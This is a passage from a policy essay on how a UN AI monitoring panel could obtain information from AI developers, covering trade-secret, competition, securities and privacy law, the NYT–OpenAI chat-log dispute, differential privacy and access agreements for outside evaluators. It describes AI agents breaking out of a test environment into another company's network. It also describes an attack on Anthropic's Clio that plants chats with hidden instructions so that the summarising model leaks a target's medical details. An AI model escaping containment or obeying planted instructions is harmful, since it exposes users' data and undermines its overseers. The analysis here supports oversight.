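Finally, a non-disclosure agreement can cover almost anything, including facts of no commercial value. Developers often sign such agreements to license other companies' confidential information for building and testing models (Martinez, 2025). An incident record might therefore contain a contractor's material that the developer has no right to pass on. Many of these contracts allow disclosure when the law requires it, but a request from the UN Panel is not legally binding. The developer would have to ask the contractor for permission or leave the material out.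 A simple remedy for future contracts is a clause that permits confidential disclosure to a named international body.

### The argument for refusal

Put at its simplest, the case for withholding information from a UN body runs as follows:

1. The information is valuable because it is secret.
2. Disclosure destroys that value.
3. Giving the information to a UN body is disclosure.
4. A developer may therefore refuse to give it.

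*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) summarises the argument about incentives that underlies the claim about value. Companies spend heavily on their systems and would spend less if competitors could copy the results for free. This argument is a serious one when applied to the methods used to build a model. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that learned such a method would save a great deal of money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) criticises how little outsiders know, but it also accepts that some limits on disclosure are necessary.

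The argument is much weaker for information that rivals already have or could not use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a developer loses little or nothing by publishing what its competitors know. In computer security, companies long warned that openness would damage innovation, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds that growing transparency does not appear to have crippled the industry. The comparison with AI is suggestive at best, because publishing a software flaw is very different from publishing a training method.

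A trade secret is lost when it is published, but not when its holder tells someone who is bound to keep it. Both are called "disclosure" in the argument for refusal. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron*, a 1974 case, the US Supreme Court repeated the established rule that a secret survives when its holder reveals it to another person "in confidence". Companies could hardly operate without this rule, since they have to share secrets with employees, suppliers and auditors. Courts also examine trade secrets, and under the EU directive a judge can limit the number of people who see a document and publish a judgment with the secret passages removed. The four developers that showed METR their internal models did not make those models public knowledge by doing so.

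However, the rule protects a developer only if the recipient has a duty of confidence. If a company emailed its test methods to 40 experts who had signed nothing, a court might question whether it had taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. The UN Panel has no confidentiality rules, so a developer's lawyer could reasonably object to giving it secrets today. A signed agreement with each person who sees the material would remove most of the difficulty.

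A developer may refuse the UN Panel's requests for information because no law obliges it to answer, whether or not the information has commercial value. If a state required it to answer, trade secrecy would not by itself be a defence.

The US Constitution complicates this, because it forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and trade secrets can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). From 1972 to 1978, the law explicitly guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets. That guarantee gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation of confidentiality, so the government would owe compensation if it later disclosed the data. Disclosing data submitted without such a guarantee was not a taking.

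Later courts have disagreed about how far to extend that reasoning. In 2002 an appeals court protected the ingredient lists of Philip Morris cigarettes even though nobody had promised the company secrecy, as Hattingh recounts. In 2025 another appeals court voted two to one to uphold an Oregon law that lets the state publish drugmakers' trade secrets when this is in the public interest, PYMNTS reported. The drugmakers' association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court whether companies in "highly regulated" industries have no protected expectations at all. xAI (2026) filed a brief arguing that the Oregon ruling endangers its own proprietary information. In June the justices asked the federal government for its opinion (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

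Monsanto's case and the disputes since mainly concern publication. Hattingh notes that confidential disclosure to a regulator might meet some of the public's need with less harm to the company. The UN is not subject to the American takings rule, but a monitoring body should still learn from Monsanto's case and, before accepting developers' data, tell them what it will publish.

### What happens after a leak

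Suppose an official who received a developer's training method in confidence gives it to a competitor. In the EU, the official has acted unlawfully by breaching a duty of confidence. The competitor has also acted unlawfully if it knew, or should have known, where the method came from. A court can order both to stop using the method and destroy their copies, and can award damages. The developer still has a trade secret, because one competitor's knowledge of the method does not make it generally known.

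If the official posts the method online, the developer can still sue the official, but no court can make the method secret again. Engineers who read it without knowing it was confidential may have used it in their own work before anyone warns them. Damages would have to compensate for the loss, and an official could not pay for a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The UN could pay, but its legal immunity may prevent the developer from suing it.

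So a developer can accept that sharing information confidentially preserves its rights and still reasonably refuse, if it thinks a leak is likely and the remedy is poor. This is the best argument for refusal, but its strength depends heavily on what the UN body asks for, since a leaked incident count would cause only brief bad press while the loss from leaked model weights would be permanent.

### Competitors and shareholders

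Competition law limits what developers may tell each other. In the EU and the United States, rivals can break the law by exchanging information that helps them coordinate, such as planned prices, launch dates or capacity. Passing the information through a third party doesn't make the exchange legal. The Trade Secrets Directive doesn't change these rules.

A developer that reports confidentially to a UN body is not exchanging information with a rival, and most safety information has little to do with prices or launches. But rivals could learn each other's confidential information from what the body sends back. If only two developers report how many large training runs they plan, and the body publishes the total, each can subtract its own number to find the other's. If three developers report, each can work out the combined number for the other two.

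American authorities used to offer a rule of thumb for health care surveys. A third party had to collect the data, the figures had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. The authorities withdrew the rule in 2023, partly because modern software can extract more from old and aggregated data. There are so few frontier developers that a UN body might struggle to meet even the old standard. The body should keep developers' commercial plans out of its reports and should not let one developer's staff sit in a working group that reads another's submissions.

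Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are listed companies, so they must also follow rules on disclosure to investors. Under the US rule, Regulation FD, a listed company that gives important non-public information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, must also make it public. A UN body does not fall into either group, though one of its experts might own shares. The rule does not apply if the recipient has expressly agreed to keep the information confidential. EU law likewise lets a company share inside information in the normal course of its duties, but the company must publish the information if the recipient owes no duty of confidentiality.

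Securities law therefore gives developers no reason to withhold information from a body with proper confidentiality agreements. The body would also have to forbid its experts from trading in developers' shares and record who had seen which information. Before publishing a finding that could move a share price, it should warn the company, so that the company can inform all its investors at the same time.

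### How regulators test claims of secrecy

A company has little reason to limit what it claims as a trade secret when nobody checks. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the underlying paradox: outsiders cannot tell whether information qualifies as a trade secret without seeing it, and the company says that showing it would endanger the secret. Regulators of medicines and chemicals have found ways around this problem.

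In 2007 two researchers asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for reports on trials of two slimming drugs. The agency refused, citing the manufacturers' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, a neutral investigator of complaints against EU institutions, read the reports without showing them to anyone else and concluded in 2010 that they contained no commercially confidential information. The agency then released them.

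The agency went on to release such reports more generally, and companies sued. PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the release of a trial report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The agency had already blacked out some passages, but PTC argued that the law should presume the whole report confidential. PTC lost in 2018 and again on appeal in January 2020, when the EU Court of Justice held that a company has to explain specifically how releasing each disputed passage would harm it, and that a hypothetical risk is not enough. The court's own adviser had recommended the opposite result.

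Since 2016 the agency has also published trial reports without waiting for a request. Companies propose redactions and justify them, and the agency decides which to accept. This takes staff. The agency suspended most of the work in 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it only in 2023.

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016, a company must justify most claims of confidentiality when it submits the information. The EPA reviews claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. Companies generally cannot keep health and safety studies secret. A separate law on hazardous chemicals in local communities lets a company withhold a substance's exact name, but the company must still state its general class. Anyone can petition the EPA to review the claim,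 and the company can be fined if the claim is frivolous.

A UN body could copy the EMA's procedure by asking developers for a reason for each omission, a more general substitute for the omitted information, and a date on which the confidentiality claim lapses. But it would lack the EMA's leverage. Drug companies cooperate with the EMA because they cannot sell a new medicine across the EU without its assessment, whereas a developer that ignores the UN Panel risks losing only some goodwill. The Panel could at least report which developers had declined to give reasons.

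### An incident record and a failed safety test

Suppose a developer's AI agents break out of a test environment and enter another company's network. The developer's file on the incident contains the date, the severity, the effect on the victim, the agents' logs and instructions, and a description of the software flaw they used.

The instructions and logs in an incident file probably contain trade secrets, because a competitor could learn from them how the developer trains its agents. Details of the flaw are security-sensitive until someone repairs it, and the victim may have given its account under a non-disclosure agreement. But a competitor could do almost nothing with the date, the severity and the fact that the cause has been fixed. If the record names an unreleased model, the developer can replace the name with a code. The remaining information is embarrassing, and it is enough to produce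 the count of unpublished incidents that a monitoring body needs. Anyone who checks that count against a sample of the full files would need to be bound by a duty of confidence.

A failed safety test is a harder case. Even a one-word answer of "yes" would tell the body that an unreleased model can break into a typical company's network without human help. Competitors would learn that such a model exists and that the ability can be achieved. Hattingh thinks this kind of fact could qualify as a trade secret. The trade-secret claim would be weak if a rival's public model could already do the same. Otherwise the developer has a genuine commercial interest in secrecy, and governments may also have a security interest.

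Neither interest prevents the developer from giving the result to a few people who are bound to keep it confidential. Both interests also tend to weaken over time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give some sensitive details about internal models to auditors and regulators first and publish them after a short delay. The result of a failed test could be handled the same way and published when the model is released or after a fixed number of months, whichever comes first. Without the fixed limit, a developer could keep the result secret indefinitely by using the model only inside the company.

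## Privacy: personal data in chat logs, training data and incident records

A developer can choose to share its own trade secrets, but it cannot waive its users' privacy rights for them. Privacy law restricts the sharing itself, so a developer may break the law even if the recipient signs a confidentiality agreement and keeps to it. The strictest privacy law that most developers face is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies that offer services to people in the EU. Regulators can fine a large company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking it.

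### Where personal data turn up

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The answer to the capability question normally contains none, since a test score describes a model. Chat logs contain a lot of personal data, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and describe relatives and colleagues without their consent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited an estimate that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness.

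The GDPR bans the use of personal data on certain subjects, including health, religion, politics and sex life, unless a listed exception applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, cites a court ruling on mixed data in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under that ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban, which complicates the use of chat logs.

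Training data include personal data because developers gather much of the text from the web, including forums and personal sites. Incident records may name the engineers who raised or missed an alarm, and the staff of the company that was attacked. If AI agents broke into a network, their logs may also contain copies of customer files. Incidents can be counted without this personal data, but anyone who checks the count against full records will see it.

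### Whether a model contains personal data

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so the weights might count as personal data. The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people in its training data from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice cannot count as anonymous.

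A few months before the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued its opinion on AI models, Hamburg's data protection regulator concluded that large language models do not store personal data, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. The EDPB left national regulators to assess each model case by case. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion and expects regulators to reach different conclusions.

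Two courts have since disagreed about a similar question in copyright law, though neither ruled on personal data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this amounted to copying them. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model did not store copies of the pictures it was trained on.

The dispute hardly affects a UN body that leaves the weights with the developer.

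### What the GDPR requires before a transfer

Suppose a UN body asks a developer for 10,000 conversations in which European users sought help committing fraud. The developer needs a legal basis for handing them over. It cannot claim a legal obligation, because only EU or national law can create one for this purpose, and the UN's request is voluntary. Asking the users for consent would be slow, and the fraudsters would refuse.

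The remaining legal basis is "legitimate interests", for which the EDPB describes a three-step test. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and tracking the misuse of AI could qualify. Second, sharing the data must be necessary, so the developer has to consider whether something less intrusive would do. Third, the users' interests and rights must not outweigh the reason for sharing. This depends partly on what users could reasonably expect, and few expect a UN official to read what they type into a chatbot.

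For health data and the other sensitive subjects, the developer needs an additional exception as well as legitimate interests. The exceptions that fit best, for research and for substantial public interest, depend on EU or national legislation. The EU's Digital Services Act provides for some researchers' access to data from large online platforms, but the EU has not legislated for a UN panel's access to chat logs.

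The GDPR also limits the use of personal data to purposes compatible with the one the company collected it for. The EDPB left this issue out of its opinion. This may be one of the easier requirements for the UN Panel to meet, because the regulation treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. A body that used the same conversations to investigate individual users could not rely on that rule.

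Under the principle of data minimisation, the developer may share only what the purpose requires, which probably rules out the request. Answering the usage question requires only a rate, which the developer can calculate without sending anyone's conversations. A request for a few dozen conversations to check how the developer classifies fraud would be much easier to defend.

A developer that has met all these conditions must also satisfy the EU's rules on transfers outside the EU. These treat an international organisation much like a foreign country, so they would apply even to a transfer to a UN office in Vienna. The simplest route is a decision by the European Commission that the recipient protects data adequately, but the UN has no such decision. The Commission adopted its first for an international organisation in July 2025, for the European Patent Organisation.

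Without such a decision, companies usually rely on a standard contract in which the recipient accepts audits and submits to European regulators and courts. The UN is unlikely to sign this contract, because doing so would give up part of its legal immunity. European public authorities have more flexible arrangements for sharing data with international organisations, but a private developer cannot use them by itself.

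The remaining exceptions are narrow. A company may transfer data for important reasons of public interest, but EU or national law has to recognise that interest. It may also make a one-off transfer of data about a limited number of people if it has compelling reasons and informs the regulator. This second exception might cover a single incident file, but not monthly transfers.

Privacy rules differ in other countries. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so whether an American developer can share American users' chats depends largely on state law and the developer's own privacy policy. Kenya's data protection act restricts transfers of personal data abroad, which matters if the body asks about fraud in Kenya. If the body wants comparable answers from every country, the practical choice is to design its requests so that it receives no personal data.

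### Pseudonymous data after EDPS v SRB

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, from which nobody can identify a person by any reasonably likely means. Data are pseudonymous if a company has replaced names with codes but someone could still link the data to people using additional information, such as a key. Developers and journalists often call both kinds "de-identified", which hides the legal difference.

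The EU's highest court clarified the status of pseudonymous data in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

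In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, sent to Deloitte. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify who wrote them. But the SRB could identify the writers, so it had to tell them about the recipient before sending the comments. The Court also found that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it, so its content doesn't need further analysis to establish that link.

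This ruling only partly helps a UN body. If the body received coded incident records and could not realistically identify anyone in them, it might hold no personal data under EU law. But the developer would still hold personal data, so it would need a legal basis for sharing them and would have to name the UN body, or at least that type of recipient, in its privacy notice. The judges were also applying the parallel regulation for EU institutions, and they did not directly address whether the transfer rules apply when the recipient cannot identify anyone.

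Chat logs are poorly suited to anonymisation, because removing the account name does little to hide the identity of a user who has mentioned a home village, a job and a rare disease.

### The UN's own data protection rules

European regulators could not supervise personal data once the UN had it. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from legal process and its archives are inviolable. It relies on its own data protection rules. In 2018 a committee of senior managers from across the UN system adopted ten *Personal Data Protection and Privacy Principles*. Like the GDPR, they require an agency to specify why it needs the data, limit how much it collects and how long it keeps it, and keep it secure. Before passing data to anyone else, an agency must satisfy itself that the recipient will protect it. In 2024 the Secretary-General issued a data protection policy for the UN Secretariat.

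The UN enforces these rules itself. Someone whose conversation leaked could complain to the organisation, but no independent regulator could inspect the UN or fine it, and a national court would normally have to dismiss a lawsuit. The Panel's 40 experts are not UN staff, so the UN could not discipline them as staff, and they would have to accept the rules in writing before seeing any personal data. A European regulator deciding whether to allow a transfer would probably care more about this lack of outside enforcement than about the wording of the principles.

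### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The best-documented case of an AI developer handing over chat logs under compulsion is an American copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for using their articles without permission. They first requested logs in May and June 2024 to see how often ChatGPT reproduced or drew on those articles.

The two sides argued for more than a year about how many conversations OpenAI should produce. OpenAI says in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the Times originally demanded 1.4 billion. The plaintiffs later asked for 120 million and accepted a sample of 20 million, which OpenAI drew from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI used software to remove names, passwords and other identifying details. Only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and their technical consultants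 could see the redacted chats, and they were not allowed to publish them.

OpenAI then objected to handing over the full sample. It offered instead to search the conversations for text from the Times's articles and produce the matches, or to provide general data on how people had used ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the search proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein found that Wang had given enough weight to privacy, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. He regarded the users' privacy interest as weaker than that of people whose phones the government had tapped, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The GDPR, by contrast, also protects data that people hand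 over willingly.

OpenAI had already delivered a version of the logs in December 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*, reported that she called the number "frankly mindboggling" and ordered OpenAI to redo the work with fewer redactions. OpenAI produced a more readable version on 22 January, about twenty months after the first request and a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

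The plaintiffs describe further problems in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), which gives only their side. They say that some of the newspapers' own names and web domains were still blacked out in the second version, which made it harder to search. They also say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the sample no longer represents what people used ChatGPT for.

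They also learned that OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023, though it told the court that de-identifying 20 million would be costly. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs in March 2026. OpenAI denies that it misrepresented its ability to search the logs or broke an order to preserve them, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, August 2026).

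That preservation order itself reduced users' privacy by obliging OpenAI, from May 2025, to keep chats they had deleted. The obligation ended that September, and OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the company no longer has to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

The Times took twenty months to get usable data, even with a judge who could punish delay. A UN body would have no judge and would face the same conflict over redaction. Removing too little would expose users' personal data, but a developer could also make the data useless by removing too much while claiming to protect users. The UN body and the developer should agree on the redaction rules in advance and test them on a few hundred conversations.

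But a monitoring body could accept the kind of general data on ChatGPT use that the Times turned down. Such data could not show whether the model had copied an article, but if broken down by country and type of misuse, it would be enough to answer the usage question. The body would then need some way to check OpenAI's classification.

### Clio and the analysis of conversations in bulk

Developers already produce such data for their own purposes. The best-documented tool is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, which uses AI models to summarise large numbers of conversations so that analysts need not read them. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe how it works:

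1. A small model reads each conversation and writes down what the user wanted, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards small ones, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. A grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

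Researchers have used Clio to study education and work. Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses the same kind of analysis, has included figures by country since September 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot in which outside researchers ran their own studies of how people use Claude, its AI assistant, and Anthropic published the resulting cluster summaries. A UN body could ask for a study on the same terms. Several other companies have similar tools, but Annamalai and colleagues found that the tools' documentation was not detailed enough for them to test the tools.

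The researchers tested a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical conversations mixed with real chats from a public dataset. They assumed an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 nearly identical chats about a patient who fits that description, so Clio keeps the cluster only if the target's own chat joins it. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the target's details. The privacy-grading model missed major leaks. The attack recovered the disease in up to 65 per cent of cases, and its confident answers were almost never wrong.

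Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. Auditors it hired for the August pilot could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could know a study's design and plant conversations to match it. They concede that an attacker might have to insert millions of chats into the live service, and their attack worked on fewer people as the number of conversations grew. Most users are therefore probably safe from it today. A study limited to a small country would be easier to attack because it would cover far fewer conversations.

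Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) also acknowledges that a summary identifying no individual can still reveal something sensitive about a community. For example, a finding that fraud is common among speakers of a minority language could harm speakers who have never used a chatbot.

The minimum cluster size is also a problem for the usage question, because it can remove the rare misuse in a small country that a monitoring body wants to find. People in the larger clusters may still be identifiable.

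### Differential privacy and the usage question

Differential privacy replaces these rules of thumb with a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise to a figure before publishing it, so that the published figure would be almost as likely if any one person had never used the service. Formally, take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A method M of producing published results is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

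Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with a smaller ε giving more privacy. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a particular person was in the data could be at most about 62 per cent sure after seeing the result. This limit holds however much they know about everyone else, even if they planted 49 of the chats themselves.

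The amount of noise also depends on the figure's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change it. If each person can add at most one conversation to a count, the sensitivity is 1. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the distribution is the sensitivity divided by ε, here 1 / 0.5 = 2. Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8.

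If one user can contribute up to 20 conversations, the sensitivity rises to 20, the scale to 40 and the standard deviation to about 57. The developer must ignore any conversations beyond the 20th from the same person, or the guarantee fails for the heaviest users.

Suppose a developer's classifier finds 4,200 conversations about mobile-money fraud in one country in a month and 3 in a much smaller country. The table shows the range in which the published figure would fall 95 per cent of the time.

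| Most conversations counted per user | Scale of noise | Standard deviation | True count 4,200 | True count 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4,194 to 4,206 | −3 to 9 |
| 20 | 40 | 57 | 4,080 to 4,320 | −117 to 123 |

For the larger country, the noise hardly matters. Even with 20 conversations per user, its standard deviation is only 1.3 per cent of the count, far less than the error from a classifier that wrongly flags harmless conversations. In the smaller country, noise with a scale of 2 is already about as large as the count itself. With a scale of 40, the published figure would be zero or negative 46 per cent of the time, and a reader could not tell 3 cases from 50.

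This is unavoidable, because a method that reliably distinguished 3 cases from 2 would also reveal whether one particular person was among them. If the developer counts each person once, it could reduce the standard deviation to about 0.3 by raising ε to 5. But e^5 is about 148, so the guarantee would be close to worthless.

The UN body would do better to ask how many people sought help with the fraud over a year, counting each person once. If the small country had 3 new cases every month, the annual total would be 36, and noise with a scale of 2 would leave that figure usable. The body could also combine several small countries into a region, but it would then be unable to warn one government about its own problem.

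Frequent reporting also weakens privacy. If a developer publishes a monthly count with ε = 0.5, the values add up to 6 over a year for someone who appears every month, and e^6 is about 400. A monitoring body should agree with developers on a total ε for the year and decide which figures to use it for. It should also ask each developer to publish the noise scale, so that a government reading "9 cases" knows the true number might be 3.

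The noise protects users' privacy from anyone who reads the figures, but a developer could still undercount without the UN body knowing. To check the count, either a person must examine the underlying conversations, or agreed software must do so inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that processes data without letting the computer's operator read it.

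## Access by agreement with developers

Trade-secret and privacy law allow a developer to answer most of a monitoring body's questions if they agree on suitable terms. Developers already sign such agreements with outside evaluators, who test unreleased models and read internal records. In return, the evaluators' tests help developers find faults before customers do. A UN body could offer mainly public credibility, so it should not count on getting better terms than the evaluators do.

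### Current agreements

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements and has concentrated on national security since 2025. Taxpayers fund both bodies. Developers also benefit from the testing. OpenAI credits CAISI with devising an attack on ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, and says it fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

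*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators could still only query a model and read its answers. A few government institutes had also seen chains of thought and internal documents. Evaluators often had very little time. The British institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

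Deadlines were still tight in 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, had agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got four. It had to narrow its assessment. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

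Developers have also controlled much of what evaluators publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys companies on their safety practices, that results from pre-release testing were under a non-disclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval. SecureBio now publishes its own reports on such tests. It first shows each report to the developer, who can ask for confidential business information to be removed but cannot hide a bad result.

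In early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over evaluators' reports, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information and evaluators may disclose any major redactions.

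An evaluator may also soften a report without being ordered to. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after OpenAI commented on it. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two nonprofits said that, apart from these redactions, the report lost nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

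In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and let "embedded" evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares five recent arrangements.

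| Evaluator and developer | Time | What the evaluator may see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at OpenAI | Four business days | A model before its release | Developer may mark confidential business information |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, after the break-in | Six days over three visits | Transcripts of the agents' work | OpenAI redacted non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, team of six | Selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
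| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected unreleased models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | No public results on models used only inside the company |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Open-ended, with investment planned over five years | Access comparable to an employee's | Not settled in October |

METR's new assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

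Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A UN body could use the same rule, because readers would at least learn that information is missing.

The agreements differ in who pays. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Accenture also has a separate business deal to promote Anthropic's tools, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. METR takes no payment from developers, but NPR reported that it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. SecureBio sometimes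 asks companies to cover its costs and discloses when they do. A UN body should cover its own costs, since even a small subsidy would give critics grounds to dismiss a favourable finding.

None of the five arrangements would answer the usage question, because none of these evaluators studies how people in a particular country use a model. Several come close to answering the capability question. But if Transluce's restriction also applied to a UN body, the body could learn that an unreleased model had crossed a danger threshold and not be allowed to say so.

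### Three proposals for better access

Researchers published three detailed proposals in the first half of 2026. They deal with different problems: how far to trust an audit, how much to show an evaluator, and how to prevent leaks.

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits in which independent experts check a developer's safety and security claims against non-public evidence. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

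- At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole.
- At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and decisions.
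- At AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and say the leading developers should reach AAL-2 soon. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. A UN body that relies on an audit today must therefore accept that a determined company could have fooled the auditors.

They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A company might have a well-controlled public model and a riskier internal one with broader permissions. The July break-in fits this case, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. A company might also pass a test and then loosen a filter or give the model a new tool, or it might protect its product against hackers but leave the weights exposed. Auditors should therefore also look at who makes the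 company's safety decisions and how it uses its computing power, which could reveal an undisclosed training run.

Under this proposal, the public gets a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators get the full text. A UN body could ask to receive the full text too, and would then need far fewer technical staff of its own. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that the conclusions no longer apply once a model or its safeguards change. Bengio, the UN Panel's co-chair, is one of the proposal's many authors, though they did not all endorse every claim in it.

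Charnock and colleagues address how much an evaluator should see. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, because a generous allowance of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Between black-box and white-box access they place grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the model's internals, such as its activations or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They then define three access levels:

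| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Deeper access also creates risks. Someone who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and design. Someone who can retrain a model could use it for a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures familiar from other industries, including temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors read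 documents under supervision.

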